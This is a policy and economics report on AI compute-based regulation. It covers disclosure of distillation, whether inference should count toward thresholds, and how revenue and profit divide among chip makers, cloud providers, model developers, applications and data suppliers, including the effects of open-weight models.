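The student's developer would have to record the name and version of each teacher, the number of tokens it supplied, the stage of training that used them, and whether the student learned from the teacher's text or from its output probabilities. The developer would also need the teacher's total training compute. A company that distils its own model has that figure, but one that uses another firm's model usually doesn't, because developers rarely publish it. For adapted open-weight models, the record should name the original model and every later modification, with the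 compute for each where the developer can find or estimate it.

These records would still miss some capability inherited from other models, because a developer that collects trillions of tokens from the web cannot identify who or what wrote each page. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. This could mean that Z.ai distilled Claude, or only that GLM-5's training data included web pages Claude had written.

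A disclosure rule would be more practical than a new compute total. A developer could report the teacher models and original models it used, and a regulator could use that information to decide which models to test. The regulator would not have to decide what fraction of a teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations to attribute to the student, and a mistake would subject the developer to an unnecessary evaluation rather than years of unnecessary duties.

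### Counting inference

A law that added inference to the training total would need to specify which inference counts. If it counted every answer a model ever gave, harmless models would cross the threshold because they were popular. A small chatbot with 10 billion active parameters that writes a billion 500-token answers a day uses 10^22 operations daily, so it would reach 10^25 in less than three years without becoming more capable.

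Counting the computation for a single task comes closer to Ord's concern, but it has a similar weakness, because the total does not distinguish many easy questions from one very hard one. Thomson Reuters's document review can run 100 questions against 10,000 documents. If the model reads 10,000 tokens for each of those million combinations, the job takes about 3.4 × 10^20 operations. That is more than the single extended answer in Ord's scenario, even though the work is routine contract review.

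Ord's deeper objection is that a training threshold regulates potentially dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would regulate uses. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and its developer might not know at release which customers would exceed it. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative compute "used for" training fits reasoning models poorly. The Commission's later guidelines partly addressed this by counting reinforcement learning, but they still exclude compute that customers use after release.

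The operator, whoever runs the model for users, would have to record the model version, the tokens processed and generated for each task, the number of parallel attempts, and how many agents worked together. The operator would also need a definition of a task, since an agent may work for days and start other agents. Someone would then have to combine the records of every operator that ran the same model.

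Inference figures would be more useful in testing. The developer or operator could record the most inference it allows for one task, and test the model at that level with the tools its customers will have. If it later allowed ten times as much, it would test again. This would keep a safety test from measuring a weaker system than the one people use, though it wouldn't identify models before training.

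### Duties on those who run models at scale

A law could also put duties on the operators. The trigger might be the number of tokens an operator generates each month, or the computing capacity it uses for inference. Like the EU's user threshold for online platforms, a trigger based on scale would suit harms that grow with use, such as a fault that affects millions of people at once. It would be less useful for finding a single dangerous task.

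*Beyond Training* examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen have a commercial technical basis in use today. Companies already have the underlying tools for those fifteen, but this does not mean the tools are reliable enough to support a legal duty.

Cloud companies could keep some of the records, as others have proposed for training. A large training run involves an identifiable customer that rents many chips for weeks. Inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many from automated programs, so checking each customer is much harder. Monitoring individual requests would also reveal what people ask, which intrudes on privacy far more than recording how long a company trained a model. Monthly totals by operator and model would avoid most of that intrusion but would not show what anyone used the model for.

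When Thomson Reuters runs its model on rented chips, for example, the cloud company can record the chip hours. Thomson Reuters can record the model version, the tokens and the limits on each task, and the law firm using the product knows why it wanted the documents reviewed. A duty should fall on whichever of them already has the relevant fact. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines, only that person has these facts, so a regulator can't get them from a cloud company or outside operator.

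## Tracing revenue and profit through chips, data, models and applications

Part of what a customer pays for an AI application goes to the model developer, the cloud company and the chip maker. Testing the claim that value is moving from compute to data or applications requires knowing how much each of them keeps. Company accounts include several measures of this, which can support opposite conclusions about the same company in the same quarter.

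### Revenue, margins, profit and valuation

Revenue is what a company charges its customers over a period. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making and delivering the product. Operating profit is the amount left after those costs and spending on research, sales and administration, but before interest and tax. Market valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, which depends mostly on the profits they expect in later years.

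In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8 per cent and an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67 per cent of revenue. Despite these high figures, its shares had lost 40 per cent of their value in a month by 20 November, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"*. The chief executive had resigned, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had opened an inquiry into the company's accounting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* describes the inquiry as at an early stage, and it could end without charges. Nvidia's figures are the best available, but the SEC may require changes to them.

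Gross margin is harder to work out for a model developer. Compute took 58 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, warns against inferring a 42 per cent gross margin from this, because the compute bill includes more than the cost of answering customers.

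Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and a compute bill of $8.9 billion. Less than a third of that bill, under $3 billion, went to serving customers. Deducting only that part leaves more than 80 per cent of revenue, while deducting the whole bill leaves 45 per cent. The higher figure would describe the business well if Anthropic could stop training new models without losing customers. Since customers can switch to a competitor's better model, it is safer to deduct the full compute bill.

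Net profit can be misleading here because it can include changes in the value of securities, which don't come from customers. Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the company's share prospectus, attributes $72.4 billion of it to notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, raised the value of its stake by $50.5 billion, according to a quarterly filing that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes.

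Adding up revenues creates a different problem, because it counts some money more than once. If an application company collects $100 from customers and pays $40 to a model developer, which pays $23 to a cloud company, their revenues add up to $163, although customers spent only $100. Subtracting what each company pays the others from its revenue leaves $60, $17 and $23, which add up to $100.

Companies also record the same kind of sale differently. Many customers buy Anthropic's models through a cloud company's marketplace, and the cloud company takes a cut. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cut as a cost. If the cut were 20 per cent, a developer that counted only what it received would report $80 for a sale that Anthropic reports as $100. Operating profit would be the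 same under both methods, so it is a better basis than revenue for comparing developers.

### Scarcity and complementary assets

In the early 1970s the British company EMI launched the CT scanner. Within about eight years it had lost the market, largely to General Electric. The economist David Teece used the case in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) to explain why inventors often earn less from an invention than other companies do. Competitors could copy the scanner but could not quickly match General Electric's network for selling and maintaining hospital equipment.

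Teece used the term complementary assets for whatever else a customer needs before an invention is useful. When competitors can easily copy an invention, the profit tends to go to whoever owns a complementary asset that is scarce and hard to reproduce. An asset that anyone can rent at a competitive price, such as ordinary office space, earns its owner little extra profit, even though the business could not run without it.

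The theory predicts that profit will move when scarcity does, so it doesn't assign AI's profits permanently to chips, models or applications. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, is the clearest current example. Managers at SK hynix, a South Korean company that makes it, told investors in October that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply. 董 (2026) adds in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that SK hynix's capacity for this and ordinary working memory is in effect sold out until 2029. Some customers have begun to accept shorter stacks so that the limited supply can equip more chips.

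### What chip makers and cloud companies earn

| Company | Role | Period | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip design | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| SK hynix | Memory | Third quarter of 2026 | About $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | Third quarter of 2026 | $46.7 billion | About $27 billion | 59% |
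| Anthropic | Models | Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI | Models | All of 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | −160% |

SK hynix (2026) reports its results in won, and the dollar figures use the exchange rate from Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). The figures for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, come from 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

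These results cover whole companies, including sales unrelated to AI. Data centres brought in 93 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so its total is close to what it earns from AI. SK hynix also sells memory for ordinary servers. TSMC took 68 per cent of its revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, and 21 per cent from smartphones. The companies' revenues also overlap, because Nvidia uses part of its revenue to pay its manufacturers and memory suppliers.

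TSMC may have the strongest long-run position of the three, since very few companies can make the most advanced chips, but its margin is the lowest. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a small fall in its gross margin to the start of production with a new manufacturing process. TSMC also plans to spend $64 billion on plant and equipment this year, about a third of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

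It is harder to tell how much cloud companies earn from AI, because none of the three largest reports a profit for AI alone. Amazon reported an operating profit for Amazon Web Services of $24.6 billion on sales of $90.8 billion in 2023, a margin of 27 per cent, and $39.8 billion on $107.6 billion in 2024, or 37 per cent. Much of that came from ordinary storage and hosting. Renting out AI chips may well be less profitable, since the high price of the chips already includes Nvidia's profit.

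Cloud profits also depend on an estimate of how long chips will be used. A cloud company pays for its chips at once but spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. Suppose it buys chips for $60 billion, earns $20 billion a year from them and spends $4 billion a year on power and staff. If it expects them to last six years, the yearly cost of the chips is $10 billion and the operating profit is $6 billion. If it expects four years, the yearly cost is $15 billion and the profit is $1 billion, although the cash flows are the same. When capital spending is growing quickly, much of the cost has yet to be deducted from profit. SK hynix expects spending by cloud companies worldwide to grow more than 60 per cent in 2027, though its forecast may be too high because it sells to those companies.

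### What model developers earn

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

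Anthropic attributes its operating loss mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity and $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, which it describes as costing "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. If the short-notice compute had cost about 11 per cent less, Anthropic would have broken even. The kind of scarcity Teece described was therefore enough to move a developer's profit to its suppliers within a single quarter.

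Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's operating margin, excluding donation charges and share-based pay, fell from 19 per cent to 15 per cent. Excluding the donations is reasonable for judging the business, but excluding share-based pay is less so, because engineers would want cash instead. Share-based pay made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion Anthropic spent on staff that quarter.

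Competition has also started to affect prices. Nolan notes that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or 3.5 per cent of the quarter's revenue. The effect is noticeable but modest. Free model weights could push prices down further.

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's costs at $34 billion and says close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and a major shareholder. OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. These figures are a year older than Anthropic's latest ones, and in 2025 Anthropic also spent more on compute than it earned.

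### What applications earn

Companies that build products on models bought from other companies rarely report those products' results separately. Thomson Reuters, for example, reports a single set of results for its legal business, which includes both CoCounsel, its AI product, and Westlaw subscriptions.

Duolingo, a language-learning company that uses OpenAI's models, had a gross margin of about 73 per cent in 2024. Its direct costs, including app-store fees, were therefore about 27 per cent of revenue, so it must have spent less than that on models. Most of its lessons need little or no AI when a customer uses them. A company that sells programming agents, which may run for hours on one task, could easily spend more than half its revenue on model access.

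An application company keeps more of the profit when it has complementary assets. Thomson Reuters has an archive that competitors can't download, and lawyers already use its Westlaw service every day. A start-up whose product is mostly an interface to someone else's model has no such archive or established users, and the model developer can offer a similar product. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell programming tools to customers who would otherwise buy them from such a start-up.

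### What data is worth

The price of data is clearest when a developer buys a licence. In its 2024 share prospectus, the discussion site Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million over terms of two to three years. It expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024, which made licensing a useful new business for the company. By comparison, Anthropic's compute cost more than $100 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

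Legal settlements produce larger sums. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation of Anthropic's finances, lists a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors who had sued the company in California for downloading pirated copies of their books. The settlement pays about $3,000 a book for past copying and gives Anthropic no licence for future use. The amount reflects how much a jury might have awarded, and is weak evidence of how much the books improved the model. The settlement equalled a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but only about eight days of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026.

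Developers also pay experts to write and grade examples, and they buy training environments. An environment is a simulated task, such as a faulty program with tests, on which a model can practise and receive a score. Suppliers negotiate these prices privately, and developers may record the cost under research, outside services or staff. Thomson Reuters may have paid the lawyers who wrote examples many times what it spent on the final training run.

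Data that a company collects and keeps for itself has no market price at all. Accounting rules generally prevent a company from listing an archive it built over decades as an asset at its current value. An analyst can estimate that value in three ways:

- **Replacement cost** is what it would take to produce the data again. It overstates the value of data that nobody would bother to reproduce.
- **A notional licence fee** is what the company would have to pay if someone else owned the data. It needs a comparable deal, and there may be none for an archive like Westlaw.
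- **The difference in profit** compares the product with the same product built without the data.

The third method comes closest to measuring value capture. Suppose CoCounsel would earn $30 million more a year with a model trained on Westlaw than with the original Qwen, and the extra training and upkeep cost $10 million a year. The archive would then contribute $20 million a year. Thomson Reuters has measured how much Qwen's score on long legal tasks rose after further training. But that gain also reflects the lawyers' examples and the training method, and a test score doesn't measure what customers will pay for the improvement.

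In practice, the value of proprietary data appears in the profits of the application that uses it. Estimates of revenue shares based on payments between companies will therefore show a small share for data, even if it is the main reason customers choose a product.

### Following $100 from the customer

Suppose a customer spends $100 on an application whose maker buys all its model access from one developer, and that developer's costs match Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026. Calculating where the $100 goes requires seven ratios, only two of which come from accounts.

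| Ratio | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Application revenue spent on model access | 40% | Assumed |
| Developer's revenue spent on compute | 58.2% | Measured, Anthropic |
| Developer's revenue paid to data suppliers | 5% | Assumed |
| Cloud company's operating margin | 35% | Assumed, close to Amazon Web Services in 2024 |
| Cloud revenue needed to cover the cost of data centres over their life | 45% | Assumed |
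| Share of a data centre's cost that goes on chips and other equipment | 80% | Press estimate |
| Chip maker's operating margin | 66.9% | Measured, Nvidia |

The 80 per cent figure comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic's accounts at least set an upper limit on what it pays data suppliers. Its operating costs were $17.5 billion, of which compute, staff and the donation charges account for $13.6 billion. The remaining $3.9 billion, 23 per cent of revenue, covers outside data along with marketing, legal fees, offices and everything else, so data suppliers must receive less than that.

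| Layer | Receives | Passes to other layers | Keeps | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | $100.0 | $40.0 | $60.0 | Not known |
| Model developer | $40.0 | $25.3 | $14.7 | −$1.3 |
| Cloud company | $23.3 | $8.4 | $14.9 | $8.1 |
| Chip maker and its suppliers | $8.4 | None | $8.4 | $5.6 for the chip maker |
| Data suppliers | $2.0 | None | $2.0 | Not known |

The amounts in the "Keeps" column add up to $100, and those in the "Receives" column add up to almost $174. The application company keeps the most money, $60, but it has to pay its engineers and sales staff from that and may have nothing left. The chip maker receives only $8.4 but turns two thirds of it into profit. Its suppliers share $2.1, and if SK hynix and TSMC each received half of that, together they would make about $1.5 in operating profit.

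The first assumption matters most. If the application company spent $20 on model access, it would keep $80, and every amount below it in the table would halve. If it spent $60, it would keep $40, and the chip maker's profit would rise to $8.40. When a customer pays the developer directly, this assumption doesn't apply. About $58 of the $100 then goes to the cloud company and $21 to the chip maker and its suppliers, and the chip maker's profit is $14.

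Whether the cloud company earns more than the chip maker depends on its margin. If it made only 10 per cent on AI and spent the difference on its data centres, its profit would fall from $8.1 to $2.3, and the chip maker's would rise from $5.6 to $8.7. The example also counts all the equipment as Nvidia's, although Anthropic uses Google's chips too and has signed five-year leases for them worth about $161 billion. A cloud company that designs its own chips keeps part of the profit that Nvidia would otherwise make.

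### Money that returns to the company that spent it

The example starts with a customer's payment, but much of the money now spent on chips does not come from AI customers. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July at an annual rate of about $100 billion. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in a single quarter. Some of those chips are unrelated to either developer and are used to recommend videos or select advertisements. Even so, cloud companies and investors are clearly paying for chips well before AI customers have spent enough to cover them.

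Some of that money also returns to the company that provided it. In April 2026 Amazon committed to invest another $25 billion in Anthropic, $5 billion of it immediately, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic is a large customer of Amazon's cloud. If it spent the whole $5 billion there, Amazon's cloud revenue would rise by $5 billion, all of it funded by Amazon's own investment. Amazon would still have to pay for chips and electricity, and it would own more of Anthropic in return for the investment.

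Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips to Anthropic, has taken on a different risk. Dina describes a new company, funded by three banks and the investment firm Blackstone, that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom can record the sales as the chips are delivered, but part of that revenue depends on whether Anthropic can keep making its lease payments.

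Operating cash flow, the cash a business takes in from customers minus what it pays out to run, helps show whether customers or investors are funding the compute. Sacra puts Anthropic's at $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Customers were therefore covering its compute bill in 2026. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than two and a half times its revenue, so investors must have paid for much of its compute.

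Anthropic has signed $895.4 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Its original prospectus listed $630 billion in major contracts, and Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel 70 per cent of them by value. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion for the company. That money can also pay for compute, but it is investment and should not count as value that the model layer has captured.

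### Whether value has left compute since 2023

The best evidence for the claim is the fall in Anthropic's compute spending per dollar of revenue, which Parekh calculates went from $2.51 in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. That figure would have stayed the same if a constant share of AI revenue had been going to compute.

Anthropic's compute spending per dollar of revenue fell because revenue grew faster than spending. Compute spending still rose, from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026. The ratio rose again in the third quarter of 2026, to 58 cents. Revenue was $5.4 billion higher than in the second quarter and compute costs were $4.3 billion higher, so about 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue went to compute suppliers.

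Chip makers' margins have moved in the opposite direction from the claim.

| Operating margin | Third quarter of 2023 | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (quarter to late October) | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| TSMC | 42% | 51% | 59% |
| SK hynix | −20% | 47% | 80% |

Nvidia's quarterly operating profit rose from $36.0 billion to $77.5 billion in the last year of that period. The increase was more than twice Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter. Up to the autumn of 2026, profit was therefore accumulating faster in compute than in any other part of the industry for which accounts exist. Few application companies publish accounts, so they may have been gaining too, but they can't have been gaining at the chip makers' expense.

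Chip makers' high profits may not last. SK hynix went from a loss equal to 20 per cent of its revenue in 2023 to a profit equal to 80 per cent three years later, in an industry known for shortages followed by gluts. To protect itself, it has signed contracts, usually for five years, that cover more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028 and keep prices within an agreed range. Anthropic expects to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open. If supply catches up with demand, part of the chip makers' profit will pass to cloud companies, developers or customers. Training would then become cheaper, which would bring more companies over a fixed compute threshold.

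## What open weights change, and when that matters to a regulator

Open weights increase the competition that model developers face. Only a closed model's developer and the companies it licenses can sell access to the model, whereas anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight one. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5, while 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3.

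Those 16 companies were all selling the same model, so a customer could switch to the cheapest and lose little. This competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model, leaving nothing to pay for training. If a developer spent $100 million on training and hoped to recover it by charging $1 per million tokens above the running cost, it would have to sell 100 trillion tokens, while its competitors could sell the same tokens for $1 less per million.

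### What a host earns

Suppose a company hosts Qwen3.5-397B, the model that Thomson Reuters adapted, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Actual rentals in mid-October were $2.74 per chip per hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so eight chips cost $21.92 an hour. If the eight chips together generate 10,000 tokens a second when busy, and are busy half the time, they produce 18 million tokens an hour at a chip cost of $1.22 per million. The example ignores input tokens, staff and networking.

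| Price per million tokens | Revenue per hour | Chip cost per hour | Left for the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.40 | $43.20 | $21.92 | $21.28 |
| $1.80 | $32.40 | $21.92 | $10.48 |
| $1.22 | $21.96 | $21.92 | $0.04 |

Alibaba charges $2.40 per million tokens for Qwen's output. A host that matched this price would keep about half its revenue, so a competitor could charge $1.80 and still do well, and others could go lower. At $1.22, the first host would only break even. At that same price, a host with more customers, whose chips were busy 80 per cent of the time, would spend $0.76 per million tokens and keep $13 an hour. A host that paid $3.53 per chip-hour, the median advertised rate, would need $1.57 to break even and would have to leave the market. Hosting can therefore remain profitable for companies with cheap chips, efficient software or many customers.

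The speed of 10,000 tokens a second is an assumption, and the costs are sensitive to it. At 5,000 they would all double.

### Licences that ask for a share

Prices for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, have not fallen in this way. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* counts more than ten companies that offer the model. Moonshot charges about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Together AI and Modal, two American hosts, charge nearly the same, and DigitalOcean charges slightly less. These companies pay different prices for chips and use different software, so independent competition would probably have produced a wider range of prices, but Wallstreetcn found no evidence that Moonshot sets the hosts' prices.

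The licence may be part of the explanation. K3's weights are free to download, but a company that sells access to the model needs a commercial agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months. According to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026), Moonshot was asking the three cloud companies for up to 30 per cent of their K3 revenue. A host that pays 30 per cent has to cover its costs from the other 70, which raises its break-even price by 43 per cent. In the Qwen example, the break-even price would rise from $1.22 to $1.74. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reports that Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock, began offering K3 on 21 September under a revenue-sharing deal, but does not give the percentage.

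DeepSeek released V4 Pro under the MIT licence, which lets hosts of any size sell it without paying DeepSeek. But Alibaba's newer Qwen licence requires large hosts and large sellers of AI work assistants, including coding and office tools, to get separate permission. Thomson Reuters pays nothing for Qwen3.5, but it might have to negotiate with Alibaba if it moved to a newer version.

Wallstreetcn doubts that Moonshot can charge 30 per cent for long. A rival could release an equally good model within months, on easier terms, and hosts would then have little reason to keep paying.

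### Why companies release weights

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain and lose by being open. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so longer-term aims must explain much of the decision to be open.

Those aims are easiest to see when the developer sells something else that customers need. Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model on 1 December, explaining that customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. But many will prefer to let Amazon host it, which The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) identifies as a likely benefit to Amazon's cloud business. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) adds that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips.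 Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026) reports that the model's fastest mode, still in limited preview, uses those chips. In Teece's terms, Amazon is giving away an invention and charging for the complementary asset. Ergo's licence also requires hosts above a $20 million revenue limit to make an agreement with Amazon, so a large competitor can't simply take the business.

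Moonshot is in almost the opposite position, with a popular model but too few chips. It stopped accepting new subscribers in July because it lacked computing capacity, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). When other companies host its K3 model, Moonshot can reach customers abroad without buying the chips to serve them.

Outside support may also make it easier to give a model away. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi suggests that Chinese developers may have saved money by distilling closed models and may benefit from state industrial policy, but acknowledges that the second point is partly speculation.

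### What buyers actually choose

Nagle and Yue studied data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many different models. Open models handled 21 per cent of the tokens and earned 4 per cent of the revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, compared with $76,000 for DeepSeek's. Open models cost about a sixth as much as closed models, weighted by use, and scored about 90 per cent as well on a test of graduate-level science, so they should have most of the market if customers chose on price and test scores alone.

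Many customers were using closed models that cost more and scored lower than an available open one. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving all of them to the better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent and saved $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. The estimate is a large extrapolation, since OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of that market. It also assumes that customers care only about price and benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue note that customers may have had good reasons for their choices, such as the cost of switching, trust in a supplier or reluctance to use a foreign model.

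Usage has since changed a great deal. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reports that open-weight models now generate 69 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter that he could classify. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the open-weight share is probably lower elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs*, reports that Amazon's chief technology officer also sees companies moving to open models to control costs, though Amazon profits from hosting them.

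Open models can account for a large share of tokens but a small share of revenue. If they still cost a sixth as much as closed models, a 69 per cent share of tokens would bring in about a quarter of the revenue. If they cost half as much, it would bring in slightly more than half. The best open models are now closer to the second case. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists Moonshot's latest model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On a capability index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Opus 5.5 scored 58.

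### Why some buyers pay more

A three-point gap on an index may understate the difference between models, so paying twice as much for the higher score may not be wasteful. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the closed models' most impressive improvements. Amazon's results for Ergo support this. Amazon tested models on a public set of coding tasks, DeepSWE, and on private tasks from its own businesses, which it kept out of Ergo's training data. The last column covers a separate private set of very long tasks.

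| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Amazon's private coding tasks | Amazon's very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |

Ergo and Kimi beat both closed models on the public test but are well behind on the private tasks, and the gap is very large on the longest ones. Amazon designed the private tests, sells Anthropic's models and owns part of the company, so other organisations should repeat the comparison. Even so, Amazon had little reason to make its own new model look worse than it is.

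A higher success rate can justify a much higher price. Ergo cost $1.41 per private coding task. Amazon says this is a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which would put Opus at about $14. Ergo failed 35 per cent of the tasks and Opus failed 15 per cent. The two models cost the same overall if each failure costs a company $64 in engineers' time, which is less than an hour's pay for many software engineers in the United States. If failures cost more than that, Opus is cheaper.

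A company has less reason to pay extra for a model when others are about as good at the work it mostly needs. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Amazon's table gives Mistral Large 4 a score of 86.7, GPT-6 Astra 87.5 and Opus 5.5 90.8. Interconnects predicts that a few leading laboratories will keep a position like that of today's large cloud companies, but that open models will create more value in total, with the revenue spread among many firms.

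Open release has put pressure on prices, but developers can still profit from models. They keep their pricing power on difficult work as long as the best closed models stay ahead, and lose it on tasks that several open models can do.

### When a shift in value affects the trigger

If competition cut the price of Qwen's output from $2.40 to $1.22, Qwen's training compute and abilities would stay the same. Someone misusing the model could make about twice as many attempts for the same money, but the price cut wouldn't change how well a compute threshold classifies the model. A shift in profit matters to the regulator only when it also changes who can produce dangerous capability, who can afford to comply, who can intervene after release, or who keeps the records.

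### Who can produce dangerous capability

Open weights give a strong starting point to people who can't afford pre-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 that used substantially more compute for post-training. K3's weights were already public, so another company could have tried to do the same.

The law might not have covered that company. K3 uses 104.2 billion active parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba used for Qwen3, pre-training took about 2.3 × 10^25 operations. A second company that added 10^24 operations would be far below the EU's one-third test for modified models, and its addition would be 1 per cent of the American threshold.

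The added training could also reverse a safety measure. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed data about hacking from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing its weights. According to the Korean post, the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. Someone with suitable data could try to restore the lost ability. How much training that would take is unknown, but it might be very little, since the model still scores 81 per cent.

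Companies that release weights are also close behind those that don't. Nagle and Yue found that open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's science score in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. In Amazon's private coding tests, Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the previous generation of closed models. An official who finds a dangerous ability in a closed model should therefore plan for it to appear in a downloadable one, perhaps within months, though the results on very long tasks suggest some abilities take longer to spread.

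But profit can also move without giving anyone a new ability to build dangerous models. A legal software company with $5 billion in annual revenue might buy access to other companies' models and train almost nothing. If open weights make those models cheaper and law firms keep paying the same subscription, the software company keeps more of its revenue but can't build a dangerous model any more easily than before. A compute threshold leaves it out, as a law about catastrophic risk from new models should. If the company gave agents access to its clients' computer systems, lawmakers might want rules for those agents because of what they can do there, not because of the company's profit.

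### Who can afford to comply

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, people can use the model without paying the developer, so its revenue may not reflect how many people use the model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $105 million in chip rental at Heim and Koessler's prices. If the model is closed and customers pay the developer $1 billion a year, the developer exceeds both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold in the three state laws, so the heavier duties apply to it.

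Suppose the developer releases the weights and the same customers pay the same $1 billion to hosts. The developer receives none of it under a licence like DeepSeek's, or $200 million if it takes a 20 per cent share. Either way it owes only the basic duties, although the model and its users are the same and the developer has less control over what they do. Even with a 30 per cent share, the developer would reach $500 million only if hosts sold about $1.7 billion a year.

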